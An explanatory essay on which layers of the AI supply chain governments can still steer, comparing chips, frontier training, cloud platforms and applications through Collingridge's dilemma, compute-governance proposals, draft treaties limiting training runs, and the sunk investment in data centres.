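# Which layers of AI can still be steered: chips, frontier training, cloud platforms and applications compared

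## The dilemma of control and the layers of AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) depends on a long production chain. A few firms build the machines that print chips, others design and manufacture the chips, data centres house them by the tens of thousands, and developers use the data centres to build models for products such as phone apps. Analysts call this chain the AI stack and its stages layers. Upstream layers are nearer to the physical inputs, and downstream layers are nearer to the user. AI governance, meaning the laws, policies and company practices intended to direct the technology, can act on any layer, and researchers disagree about which to target. One argument is that some layers are still easier to change than others. Applications and the cloud platforms they run on already have users and businesses that would resist change, while only a few firms make advanced chips and train the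 most capable models. On this view, a government that can no longer control how people use AI might still be able to direct the chips and training used to produce it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The reasoning goes back to *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher. He argued that a society can easily change a technology early in its life, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

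Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, explains why the two halves of the dilemma go together. A young technology has no settled form, so its effects become visible only after firms have turned it into products and sold them widely, and people and institutions have changed their habits around them. Those changes also create groups with an interest in keeping the technology as it is, who then resist efforts to control it.

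Writers on AI have restated the problem several times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early risk adopting useless or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence leave people exposed in the meantime. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) adds the "pacing problem", the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change. Both treat AI as a single technology that changes at one pace. The argument about layers allows that the pace may differ between a chip factory and an office where people use a chatbot.

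Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, criticise later writers for citing Collingridge's famous sentence about the dilemma but neglecting the rest of his argument. Three of the neglected ideas matter here.

Entrenchment is the degree to which changing a technology has become costly, slow or politically difficult because other things now depend on it. Control cost is the cost of remedying a decision that turns out to be mistaken. Corrigibility is how easily people can correct particular errors. Collingridge distinguished it from controllability, which is how effectively, cheaply and quickly the wider society can change a technology's whole direction. For example, a region that meets its electricity needs with many small generators can stop buying them if it finds it has overestimated demand, whereas a region that has put the same money into one large plant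 can't recover it. For this reason, Collingridge preferred the option with low fixed costs when nobody can estimate the control cost in advance.

He also listed the features of an inflexible technology: a long lead time, a large unit size, heavy capital investment, and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle. Such projects may bring economies of scale once they are running, but if the decision to build them was wrong, the same features make the mistake slow and expensive to correct.

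Entrenchment can also begin with investment, well before the public depends on the result. Collingridge described an example in energy planning, which he called the hedging circle. Planners forecast high growth in demand and build enough supply to meet it, just in case. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast looks sound. Building more of the same kind of supply then seems safer than trying an alternative.

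These ideas are hard to reconcile with the argument about layers. A leading chip factory takes years to build, costs a great deal and depends on very specialised suppliers, so it has all of Collingridge's marks of inflexibility, while a chatbot has hardly any. By his checklist, the upstream end of AI should be the inflexible one. Much depends on what kind of change a government wants to make, as discussed below in the distinction between entrenchment and steerability.

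*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma hopeless. He recommended taking small steps, keeping several options open, and continuing to scrutinize technologies that were already established. Genus and Stirling argue that this advice does not settle who counts as an affected party or how such people can gain influence over powerful incumbents. They also argue that small steps are poorly suited to problems that call for fast and broad change.

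### What each layer makes and who supplies it

Analysts do not agree on how many layers AI has. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, uses five: computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, uses eight. It adds raw materials, energy, communications networks and connected devices, and has no separate layer for data. Rhodium argues for the longer list because a short list of chips, cloud and models covers areas where the United States is strong but omits magnets, batteries and device manufacturing, where China is strong. The choice of list therefore already favours some governments over others in any study of which layers they can steer.

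Computing power, or compute, comes from specialised chips, which several industries help to produce. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* traces the sequence, starting with lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon. The newest chips require lithography with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML of the Netherlands has managed to sell machines for it; its two established rivals, Nikon and Canon, have not. Chip designers use specialised software from another small group of firms, including Cadence and Synopsys. The leading designer of AI chips is Nvidia, an American company whose graphics processing units (GPUs) were originally meant for video games but suit AI because they carry out many calculations at once. AMD competes with it directly, while Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design chips largely for their own use. In China, Huawei competes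 with Nvidia and had an estimated 28% of the country's AI chip market in 2025.

Nvidia owns no factories. It sends its designs to a foundry, a plant that manufactures chips for other companies. For AI chips, the foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), with Samsung and Intel some way behind. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the memory chips that sit beside the processors. After fabrication, specialised plants cut, package and test the chips, though TSMC increasingly does this itself for the most advanced products.

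The finished chips go into data centres, which also need electricity, cooling and fast network connections. Some companies build data centres for their own use. Others rent out the capacity, a business known as cloud computing. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud lead the market outside China. Oracle and newer specialists such as CoreWeave also sell computing power to AI developers, and Alibaba and Tencent run large clouds from China.

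Developers then need text, image, audio and video data from public and private collections. Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025), in *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, expect companies with their own user data to benefit as public data runs short. Developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta in the United States, and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, use data and compute to produce models that other people can adapt to many purposes.

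Applications are at the top of the stack. They are easy to confuse with models because companies market the two together. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is an application that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. A hospital or bank that "uses AI" nearly always uses an application, often one that a company has built on another company's model.

Some companies work in several layers of AI at once. Frost and colleagues used a language model to classify the businesses that large American AI firms described in their annual filings. On average, each firm worked in two of the five layers in the early 2000s and in three to four recently, but ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix have stayed close to their specialities. A rule about lithography machines therefore falls on a company that does little else. Companies subject to a rule about cloud services also design chips,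 train models and sell applications, and can weigh the rule against all those interests.

### Training, inference and the place of the cloud

Chips in data centres have two uses. The first is training, which turns data into a model. In pre-training, the longest stage, the model processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model with more examples and feedback on its answers. This stage needs less computing power but much more human labour. Frontier training means training the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

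The second job is inference, which means running a finished model. It happens whenever a chatbot plans a trip for someone or a coding tool suggests a line to a programmer. While a frontier training run is a large, long project by a company that had to assemble the hardware for it, inference consists of an enormous number of small events spread across the customers of every application.

A trained model is a file. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access. Others publish it as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. The developer cannot recall an open-weight model after release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a model kept on the developer's servers. This irreversibility does not result from entrenchment in Collingridge's sense, because it begins on the day of publication, before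 any business depends on the model.

The boundary between the two jobs has also blurred. Much of developers' recent progress has come from "reasoning" systems, which use extra compute when they run to work through a problem in steps. Developers also use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a stronger one at a fraction of the cost. A government that watched only the largest training runs would miss part of what makes a system capable.

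Both jobs are done in the same kind of data centre, and often in the same one. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes compute providers, the firms that supply data-centre capacity, as an intermediate node between regulators and AI companies. This complicates the argument that the upstream layers, chips and frontier training, are still open to change while cloud platforms downstream are already hard to change. The cloud lies between chips and training, since most developers get access to chips through it and training happens on it, so the layers do not become steadily harder to change further downstream.

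Cloud providers' position could help or hinder a regulator. A measure that restricts data centres in order to slow training may also disrupt the hospitals, shops and ministries whose software runs on the same machines. Heim and colleagues think providers could be more selective. Using billing records and basic technical data, which they mostly hold already, providers could probably tell a large training run from inference and estimate how much compute it had used. They could then keep records, check customers' identities and refuse service to those who break the rules. At present, they would need access to a customer's private code and data to learn what data the customer trained on or whether it had carried out a given safety test. Several of the largest providers also have a conflict of interest, because they develop frontier models themselves or have invested in companies that do. Still,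 when customers cannot easily leave a platform, it is hard to change but well placed to enforce conditions on them.

### Entrenchment, concentration and steerability

Much of the debate conflates three properties that can occur separately. Entrenchment, as above, is how much depends on a technology staying as it is. Concentration is how few firms or countries supply a layer. Steerability is whether a particular authority can redirect the layer soon enough to be useful, without more expense or disruption than it will accept.

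The chip layer shows that a layer can be both concentrated and entrenched. Nvidia sells the great majority of AI chips, and it bundles them with CUDA, its software for programming them, which has become the industry standard. Developers have written their code for CUDA and trained their staff on it, so a rival with an equally fast chip would still have to persuade them to rewrite that code and retrain those staff. Gambacorta and Shreeti regard these switching costs as one reason competitors struggle. The chip layer can therefore be hard to change even though one supplier dominates it.

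Dependence on a supplier can also be confused with dependence on a technology, but the two call for different remedies. Cloud providers tie customers to their services by charging "egress fees" to move data elsewhere and by using proprietary software that makes the move harder still. If a competition authority abolished the fees and made switching easy, the economy would still depend on cloud computing as much as before.

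How far a layer of AI can be steered depends on who is trying to steer it. ASML's chipmaking machines are a chokepoint, meaning a part of the supply chain that one or a few suppliers control and that buyers cannot replace quickly. But ASML is in the Netherlands, and TSMC, which manufactures advanced chips, is in Taiwan. Rhodium Group observes that American dominance in advanced chips depends on foreign manufacturers and on single suppliers of equipment and materials across Asia and Europe. The same layer may therefore be steerable for a coalition, partly steerable for the United States and hardly steerable for a government that hosts none of the firms.

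The distinction also eases the difficulty with Collingridge's checklist. Redesigning or replacing a chip factory would take years and a fortune, while deciding who may buy its chips takes a licensing rule and the means to enforce it. The control cost is high for redesign but may be low for restricting sales, which is what most proposals to act on chips involve. Supporters of these proposals add that compute is, in the words of *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" in ways that a model's abilities are not. It is a separate question whether a rule about buyers can change what developers eventually build or only who builds it first.

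### Why the dilemma is worse for some technologies than for others

*The Closing Window* (2026) examines whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development should they want to. The argument about layers narrows this to whether control of chips and training can last after control over use is lost. For the answer to be favourable, that upstream control must both last and be able to limit the harms people care about.

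Parson's study suggests that the answer could differ from layer to layer. Parson distinguishes knowledge conditions (what the risks are, which activities affect them and how) from control conditions, which include technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. After reviewing about forty years of environmental, health and safety regulation, Parson concludes that the dilemma is real but far less disabling than its starkest versions imply, because strength in one set of conditions can make up for weakness in the other.

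Parson counts civil aviation and nuclear power as successes in controlling technology, although Collingridge thought nuclear power best displayed his dilemma. The risks were indeed hard to assess, because serious accidents are rare and the systems involved are too complex to analyse fully in advance. But engineers could build in several layers of protection, and the determinants of risk sat in a relatively small number of facilities, or in highly standardised aircraft, run by technically competent operators. Hardly anyone opposed strict control as such, and precaution became part of the equipment and the daily routine. Parson concedes that a few decades without many deaths may be too short a record for judging rare catastrophes, and does not count the handling of nuclear waste or the diversion of material to weapons as part of the success.

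Control has been less successful where the harm depends on how people use a versatile product, such as a smartphone or firearm, to take two of Parson's examples. Regulators must then police millions of users, which soon conflicts with those users' liberties. Control has also been less successful for technologies with no clear boundary, where one name refers to many different activities and rules cover too much or too little. Parson includes artificial intelligence among these technologies.

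Dividing AI into layers partly changes this diagnosis. AI as a whole and its everyday use both belong with the hard cases, but a lithography plant or a training run on a hundred thousand chips is more like an airline or a power station, with few sites, expert operators and expensive equipment. The comparison is limited, because a reactor accident starts in the reactor, while a model can do damage in someone's bank account or on a hospital ward even if the data centre where it was trained runs perfectly. Supervising the facility therefore reaches only the risks that training itself determines. AI also lacks the broad agreement on strict control that Parson found in aviation and nuclear safety, and governments compete with one another over the leading models.

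Parson considers a closer parallel, gene-editing kits, then coming on sale for about $200. Once thousands of hobbyists own such a capability, Parson sees two broad options: intervene earlier, in research and in the creation and distribution of the tools, or give up and hope for the best. The case for acting on chips and frontier training applies the first option to AI. Parson acknowledges that intervening earlier would require regulators to impose controls before they understood the risk well, revise them as they learned, and take over some decisions that now belong to elected bodies.

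## The case for acting on chips and training runs

Parson's first option, intervening earlier, works only if a government can find and control something early in the chain. Supporters of compute governance, meaning rules that act on AI through the chips, data centres and training runs it needs, think computing power fits that description. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, made the founding case in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They disagreed about which measures would be wise, so they set out what control of compute makes possible and left the choice open. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* relied on much the same reasoning two years later.

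The case for acting on chips and training runs starts from the link between compute and capability. Researchers have found that a model's basic performance improves smoothly as its developer increases compute, data and model size, a pattern known as "scaling laws". Between 2010 and 2023, the compute used to train notable systems doubled about every six months, while the computation a dollar could buy doubled only every two years or so. Developers made up the difference by spending more to buy more chips. As long as that continues, the most capable models will come from the few organisations that can afford the hardware.

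### What sets compute apart

Large concentrations of compute are hard to hide. An AI supercomputer holds tens of thousands of chips, draws as much power as tens of thousands of American homes, and requires permits and a building that can cost several billion dollars. Sastry and colleagues concede that a determined government could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. They add that a satellite image of the building doesn't show what the chips inside are doing, and that most large data centres contain mainly general-purpose hardware.

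Chips are also excludable, meaning their owner can keep other people from using them. Anyone who wants to run a calculation has to own or rent chips, and the owner can cut off a renter. By contrast, once someone has published a dataset or an algorithm, copies spread at almost no cost, and withdrawing the original does not stop them. In the 1970s, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

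A regulator can also measure compute. Chips have known speeds and memory sizes, and an inspector can count them, so a rule can set an exact limit. Talent has no comparable measure. Citation counts are a poor guide to what a researcher might invent, and a government that tried to ration researchers would soon infringe their privacy and freedom of association.

The last property is the concentrated supply chain, which strengthens the other three. Few companies supply advanced chips or the machines that make them, so a regulator has few places to watch. New suppliers can't appear quickly, because extreme ultraviolet lithography took decades and billions of dollars to develop. A secret factory making chips near the leading edge is therefore unlikely.

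Sastry and colleagues summarise the comparison in a set of ratings, which are their own judgements:

| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Concentration of supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

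The bottom row matters most for deciding when to apply controls. Few organisations can make a leading model, but the finished model file is much harder to find than the data centre that produced it.

### How visible a training run is

The unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step by a computer. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can in theory perform 990 trillion operations a second. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that each delivers 400 trillion useful operations a second, or 4 × 10^14. The sum is then:

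- 10^26 FLOP ÷ 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days
- 2.9 million chip-days ÷ 30,000 chips ≈ 96 days

Sastry and colleagues assume that chips reach only 30% of their theoretical speed, so the same run would take about 130 days. By their electricity figures, 30,000 H100s would draw about 38 megawatts continuously throughout the run, excluding cooling and networking. At a 2023 cloud price of about $5.60 per chip-hour, the 96-day run would cost roughly $390 million.

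A developer could use fewer chips to attract less attention, but the training run would take much longer. With 1,000 chips, it would last almost eight years. Faster chips shorten the run, though developers have so far used the extra speed to train larger models.

Running one copy of a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. Sastry and colleagues estimate that one copy needs perhaps a few dozen. *The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives figures of 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training a frontier model and a single cluster of a few chips for running it. The leading open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. A company that serves millions of customers still needs thousands of chips, and inference in total uses more compute than training does. But someone who wants only one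 copy can run it on so few chips that no regulator would notice.

Because of this asymmetry, Sastry and colleagues think that rules on the use of AI are necessary but can't prevent the worst harms alone. Regulators could not reliably find every copy of a model, especially after a theft or a public release. The harm also doesn't have to be proportional to the number of copies, because one person could use one copy to design a pathogen and then share the design. A government that wants to prevent such a model from existing has to act while its developer still needs a large data centre to train it.

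### Seeing, allocating and enforcing

Sastry and colleagues say a government could use this leverage to see more of what developers are building, influence who gets the resources to build it, and enforce rules on those who do.

Making chip sales and large computing jobs visible to regulators requires the least intervention. Cloud providers could give a regulator their records of very large jobs, and chipmakers could record each sale in an international registry. Network traffic would help distinguish training from inference, since a cluster that serves customers constantly exchanges data with the internet, while one used for training mostly reads data stored on site.

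Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, goes further in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposing that frontier developers regularly report how they divide their compute between improving their models, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. Lifland argues that nearly any limit on AI research needs such audits, even one that doesn't mention compute, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

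Allocation means changing who gets compute and what they use it for. Governments already do this when they give university researchers time on public supercomputers. They could also subsidise work on defences against cyberattacks or pandemics, so that the defences are ready before the threats emerge. More drastically, they could slow the field by capping chip production, or by buying up advanced chips and releasing them gradually. Sastry and colleagues point out that a production cap would raise prices and hurt the buyers who can least afford chips. A reserve would need a lot of public money and give its managers unusual power over the technology.

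In the AI Futures Project's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of its compute that each company spends on making its models more capable. In their illustration, the share falls from 64% to 19%, and most of the freed capacity goes to serving customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI systems rapidly improving their successors) by a year. They think a year would probably not be enough, and would use it to set up something more durable. The cap would slow frontier development while leaving users with more computing power than before.

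To enforce rules, a regulator could require changes to the chips themselves, as well as having cloud providers refuse service. Chipmakers could limit how fast a chip exchanges data with chips outside a small authorised group, which would make it useless for a giant training run without affecting smaller jobs. A chip could also require a digital licence that expires unless a regulator renews it. A third design, modelled on the locks that stop one person from arming a nuclear weapon, would require several parties to approve a very large run before it could start. Sastry and colleagues call such enforcement "highly speculative" and warn that an attacker who took over a remote off switch could do great damage. The case for visibility is therefore considerably stronger than the case for control through hardware.

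### Keeping the option to restrain AI

*The Closing Window* uses these tools to make an argument about timing. Barnett describes the regime governments would need to stop AI development if they later came to think the risks unacceptable, but doesn't ask them to stop it now.

Governments would ban training runs that use more than a set amount of compute, measured in FLOP. They would move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres, where devices and inspectors would check that nobody was using the chips for prohibited training. They would track new chips from the factory to ensure that only those data centres received them. They would also restrict some research, mainly work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or lets developers spread a training run over many small sites. Each country would let the others verify its compliance.

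The details come from an earlier proposal by MIRI researchers, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At the rate used above, 16 such chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the chip limit would help enforce the training limit.

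The upper limit is about a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, which was released in January 2025. Scher and colleagues set it this low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability. By the estimate they use, that requirement falls by a factor of three each year. Algorithmic progress is also why they would restrict research, a step they dislike. Without that restriction, the limit on chips would have to keep shrinking until it covered home computers.

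Under Barnett's regime, people could keep using the AI systems they already have, such as a hospital's transcription software or a programmer's coding tool. He judges that these systems are not catastrophically dangerous, and leaving them alone would make restraint less burdensome and easier to defend politically. This is the clearest form of the argument about layers, because the government would leave alone the applications people depend on and control only the production of more powerful models.

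The arrangement lasts only while no catastrophically dangerous model exists. If a developer trained one, governments would have to monitor inference too, down to clusters of a few chips. Deleting the model would not be enough, because training leaves copies on many machines and no government could prove to another that it had erased them all. Barnett's definition of a dangerous model also includes one that can substantially help to develop a more dangerous successor. Winter and Bullock report in *Radical Optionality* (2026) that engineers at some leading developers say AI already writes most of the code for the next generation of systems. Writing code is only part of research, but the exemption for existing models may not last long.

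The regime also requires rivals to cooperate. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks this may be easier than it would be in a prisoner's dilemma, the common description of an AI race, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) first, 60% if a rival does, and 10% if both hold back. If the rival is racing, you have reason to race, because getting there first lowers the risk from 60% to 50%. But if the rival is holding back, racing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, so you may prefer to hold back as well. Each side then needs to be confident that the other is holding back, and verification could provide that confidence. The reasoning fails if one side's leaders don't believe in the danger.

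### Why prepare before deciding

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) distinguish the ability to halt frontier AI development from the decision to halt it. They call the ability an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt development on demand. They favour using it eventually because they expect superintelligence built with current methods to end in human extinction, but they think people who reject that forecast should still want the switch.

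*The Closing Window* argues that the preparations would cost relatively little today. Governments would find out where AI chips are, fund research on monitoring them, and require new ones to report their location. They would also keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to cooperate, make developers disclose what their models can do, and start talks between the United States and China. None of these measures would stop a training run, and they would also help a government that only wanted to slow development or require certain safety methods. Waiting could be harmful because several developments that would remove the option to intervene, such as the spread of untracked chips, are hard to reverse. Barnett adds that nobody knows how to recognise the point of no return in advance.

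The reasoning resembles that for buying insurance, and Collingridge's preference for keeping options open supports it. Its persuasiveness depends on how much of a burden the measures would impose, which Barnett does not quantify. Some seem more burdensome than others. Reporting duties require little, while chips that stop working unless they can verify their location burden every owner. Barnett would also limit small buyers' direct purchases and have them rent from the cloud instead, which would keep chips easy to track but entrench the large cloud platforms by making more businesses dependent on them.

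People who oppose a halt to AI development can still accept the argument from preserving options. Winter and Bullock, for example, oppose a moratorium and expect new technologies to bring net benefits in the long run, as most have. They argue that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody knows how, that some government oversight of a technology with such military importance is inevitable, and that governments need years to build the ability to provide it. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on becoming competent to regulate. In their view, even a 5% chance that a measure helps would justify its cost to taxpayers.

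Most of the recommendations concern information and people. They include reporting rules, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better security at AI companies and higher pay for experts in public service. By one estimate, an abandoned American reporting rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

Winter and Bullock are also wary of fixing numbers in law, and would let an agency define a frontier model and update the definition. A vetoed Californian bill, SB 1047, would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind R1. Winter and Bullock's version of the case for preserving options is acceptable to more people, but it gives less support to acting on chips in particular, because much of the capacity they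 want would be equally useful to a government that regulated companies or applications.

### The danger of concentrated power

A government able to stop a training run could use the same power against its critics or to protect favoured companies. Supporters of compute governance mostly acknowledge this danger, and Sastry and colleagues warn that such controls could help entrench authoritarian regimes. To reduce the risk, they would limit the scope of the rules. They estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 was a high-end AI chip for data centres, so the rules could exempt phones, laptops and game consoles. They would also reserve advance controls for harms too large to compensate for afterwards, review the rules at least once a year, and write limits on the regulator's powers into law.

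That reply works for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which no university laboratory or start-up was near when they wrote. It is weaker for the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, because a laboratory or small company can own more than 16 advanced chips. They defend the treaty by comparing it with what they expect without it, which is a private company building superintelligence with little public oversight. They say that if the company could control the superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled power. The comparison persuades only those who think superintelligence is a real prospect. Anyone else would be accepting a definite new power to guard against a danger they consider speculative. Even Barnett and Scher rated the risk of lasting authoritarian rule as medium under their preferred scenario, the same as under light regulation.

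Winter and Bullock favor powers that help a government protect its citizens without making it much easier for the government to threaten them. An agency that is good at testing models meets that condition. They left broad emergency powers out of their proposals because these do not meet it, although a sudden crisis might call for them. They also suggest that officials use only AI systems built to refuse illegal orders.

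Carlsmith cites aircraft regulation as a model for overseeing companies without concentrating power among them. The American aviation regulator certifies planes without building any, and several manufacturers still compete. A domestic AI regulator could likewise approve training runs without owning a model or merging the developers. Keeping oversight separate from development is harder between rival countries. Judging whether a new model is safe may require access to its developer's most valuable secrets, and neither the United States nor China would readily show them to a body that employed the other's citizens. Governments would then be tempted to put all development into one joint project or let the strongest country enforce the rules. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date. He supports building the capacity to restrain AI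 development, but concentration of power remains one of his main worries about using it.

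## The case that chips and data centres are already locked in

Supporters of compute governance see the small number of suppliers as an advantage because regulators have few places to watch. Critics agree that there are few suppliers but doubt that this makes them easy to steer. If a badly designed rule disrupts a sole supplier, a government has no alternative to turn to. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration along the AI supply chain, cites Barrot and Sauvagnat's finding that when natural disasters hit suppliers, their customers suffered large losses, mainly where the missing input was specialised and hard to replace. A rule that stopped work at ASML or TSMC would hurt chip buyers in the same way, which gives officials a reason to be timid.

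The AI Now Institute, an American research group that wants to reduce the power of large technology companies, sees the concentration as a problem in itself. Vipra and Myers West, writing for the institute in 2023, said that one or a few firms monopolise key points in the supply of computing power. If those firms are as powerful as the institute believes, a regulator who needs their cooperation may write rules that suit them.

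### Chip factories and data centres by Collingridge's test

Chip factories, lithography machines and large data centres all have the traits Collingridge linked to inflexibility: long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and specialised infrastructure. TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024. By March 2025 it planned to spend $165 billion in the state. ASML's newest type of lithography machine costs about €350 million, weighs about 150 tonnes and can be used only in a factory designed to hold it.

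Data centres are quicker to build, but the largest are now on the scale of power stations. The research group Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking of the largest AI data centres lists Colossus 2 as the biggest in operation, with 946 megawatts of computing equipment, about 25 times the power needed for the 30,000-chip training run worked out earlier. Many more are on the way. According to 东方财富网's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a Chinese news report on the International Energy Agency (IEA), fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 gigawatts, which is roughly Britain's peak demand and averages more than 500 megawatts per project.

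Sites of this size need their own infrastructure. Their power demand swings so fast that on-site gas plants can struggle to follow it, so IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes on-site batteries as a critical technology for the next generation of data centres. The trade magazine Modern Power Systems reports shortages of gas turbines and transformers as well as chips. Grid connections are also scarce. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects in connection queues worldwide, though that total includes wind farms, solar farms and storage as well as data centres.

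Software is far more flexible by the same test. A chatbot's developer can change its filters for every user in an afternoon and reverse the change the next day if the result is bad. But Collingridge's criteria do not measure how many people would object to a change. A bank that has rebuilt its customer service around a chatbot may resist losing it, even if the developer could easily switch it off.

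The test also gives different results for different parts of a data centre. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), an analyst's review of the big cloud companies' accounts, quotes figures from Alphabet, Google's owner. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The other 35% went on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years.

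The stock of chips is even younger than a six-year life suggests. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales grow steadily at that rate, chips sold in the previous twelve months make up 60% of all the computing power ever sold (1 − 1/2.5). A rule that applied only to new chips would therefore cover most of the world's AI compute after a year of such growth. The buildings and their power supply are much harder to change than the chips inside them.

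### The money already committed

Five American companies plan capital spending totalling $828 billion in 2026, nearly as much as the United States spends on defence in a year, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, up to $88 billion. Fitzgerald, who leaves out SpaceX, reports that the other four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027 "barring some serious 'pacing' of the AI market".

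Contracts commit companies to spending beyond their current budgets. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports from Alphabet's October filing with American regulators that the company had promised to buy $924.4 billion of goods and services, including chips, servers and electricity as well as unrelated items such as video rights. Alphabet had also signed $130.5 billion of leases that had not yet begun, for data centres and energy. It had given a further $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment, so it may have to pay if a tenant in one of those buildings cannot. Meta has agreed to fund a fifth of two projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will start paying rent on them only in 2028 and 2029.

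A limit on construction would therefore affect landlords, lenders and electricity suppliers as well as the technology companies. According to 金融界's *科技巨头AI投资狂潮 总投入突破1万亿美元* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news site, whether the investment pays off also depends partly on OpenAI and Anthropic raising enough money to honour their multi-year contracts for computing power. If a rule made either company's next model less attractive to investors, the cloud companies could lose a customer they had already built data centres for.

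The spending has also made the wider economy more exposed to trouble at the five companies. All but Microsoft spent more in the third quarter than their operations brought in, and several are borrowing. The economist Aleksandar Tomic warned in an interview with Quiroz-Gutierrez that such trouble could spread through the stock market and raise other businesses' borrowing costs. On 30 October, Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value. Any government considering a limit on data centres would have to weigh its effect on pension funds.

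However, that fall doesn't clearly support the case for lock-in, because investors sold partly out of worry that the companies were spending too much. A disappointing forecast from the chipmaker Intel also contributed. Shareholders who want their money back sooner might welcome a rule that made every competitor slow down at once.

### Does the build-out create its own demand?

In Collingridge's hedging circle, planners build for a generous forecast, and the plentiful supply then creates the demand they predicted. Genus and Stirling explain that planners keep doing this because they equate the harm from error with the harm from failing to meet the forecast, so a shortage looks disastrous and overbuilding looks prudent.

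Cloud companies also have strong reasons to keep building data centres. If they build too little, they risk losing customers to a rival for years, whereas they can hope to fill any excess space later. Amazon told investors in October that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and that it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 to make this possible.

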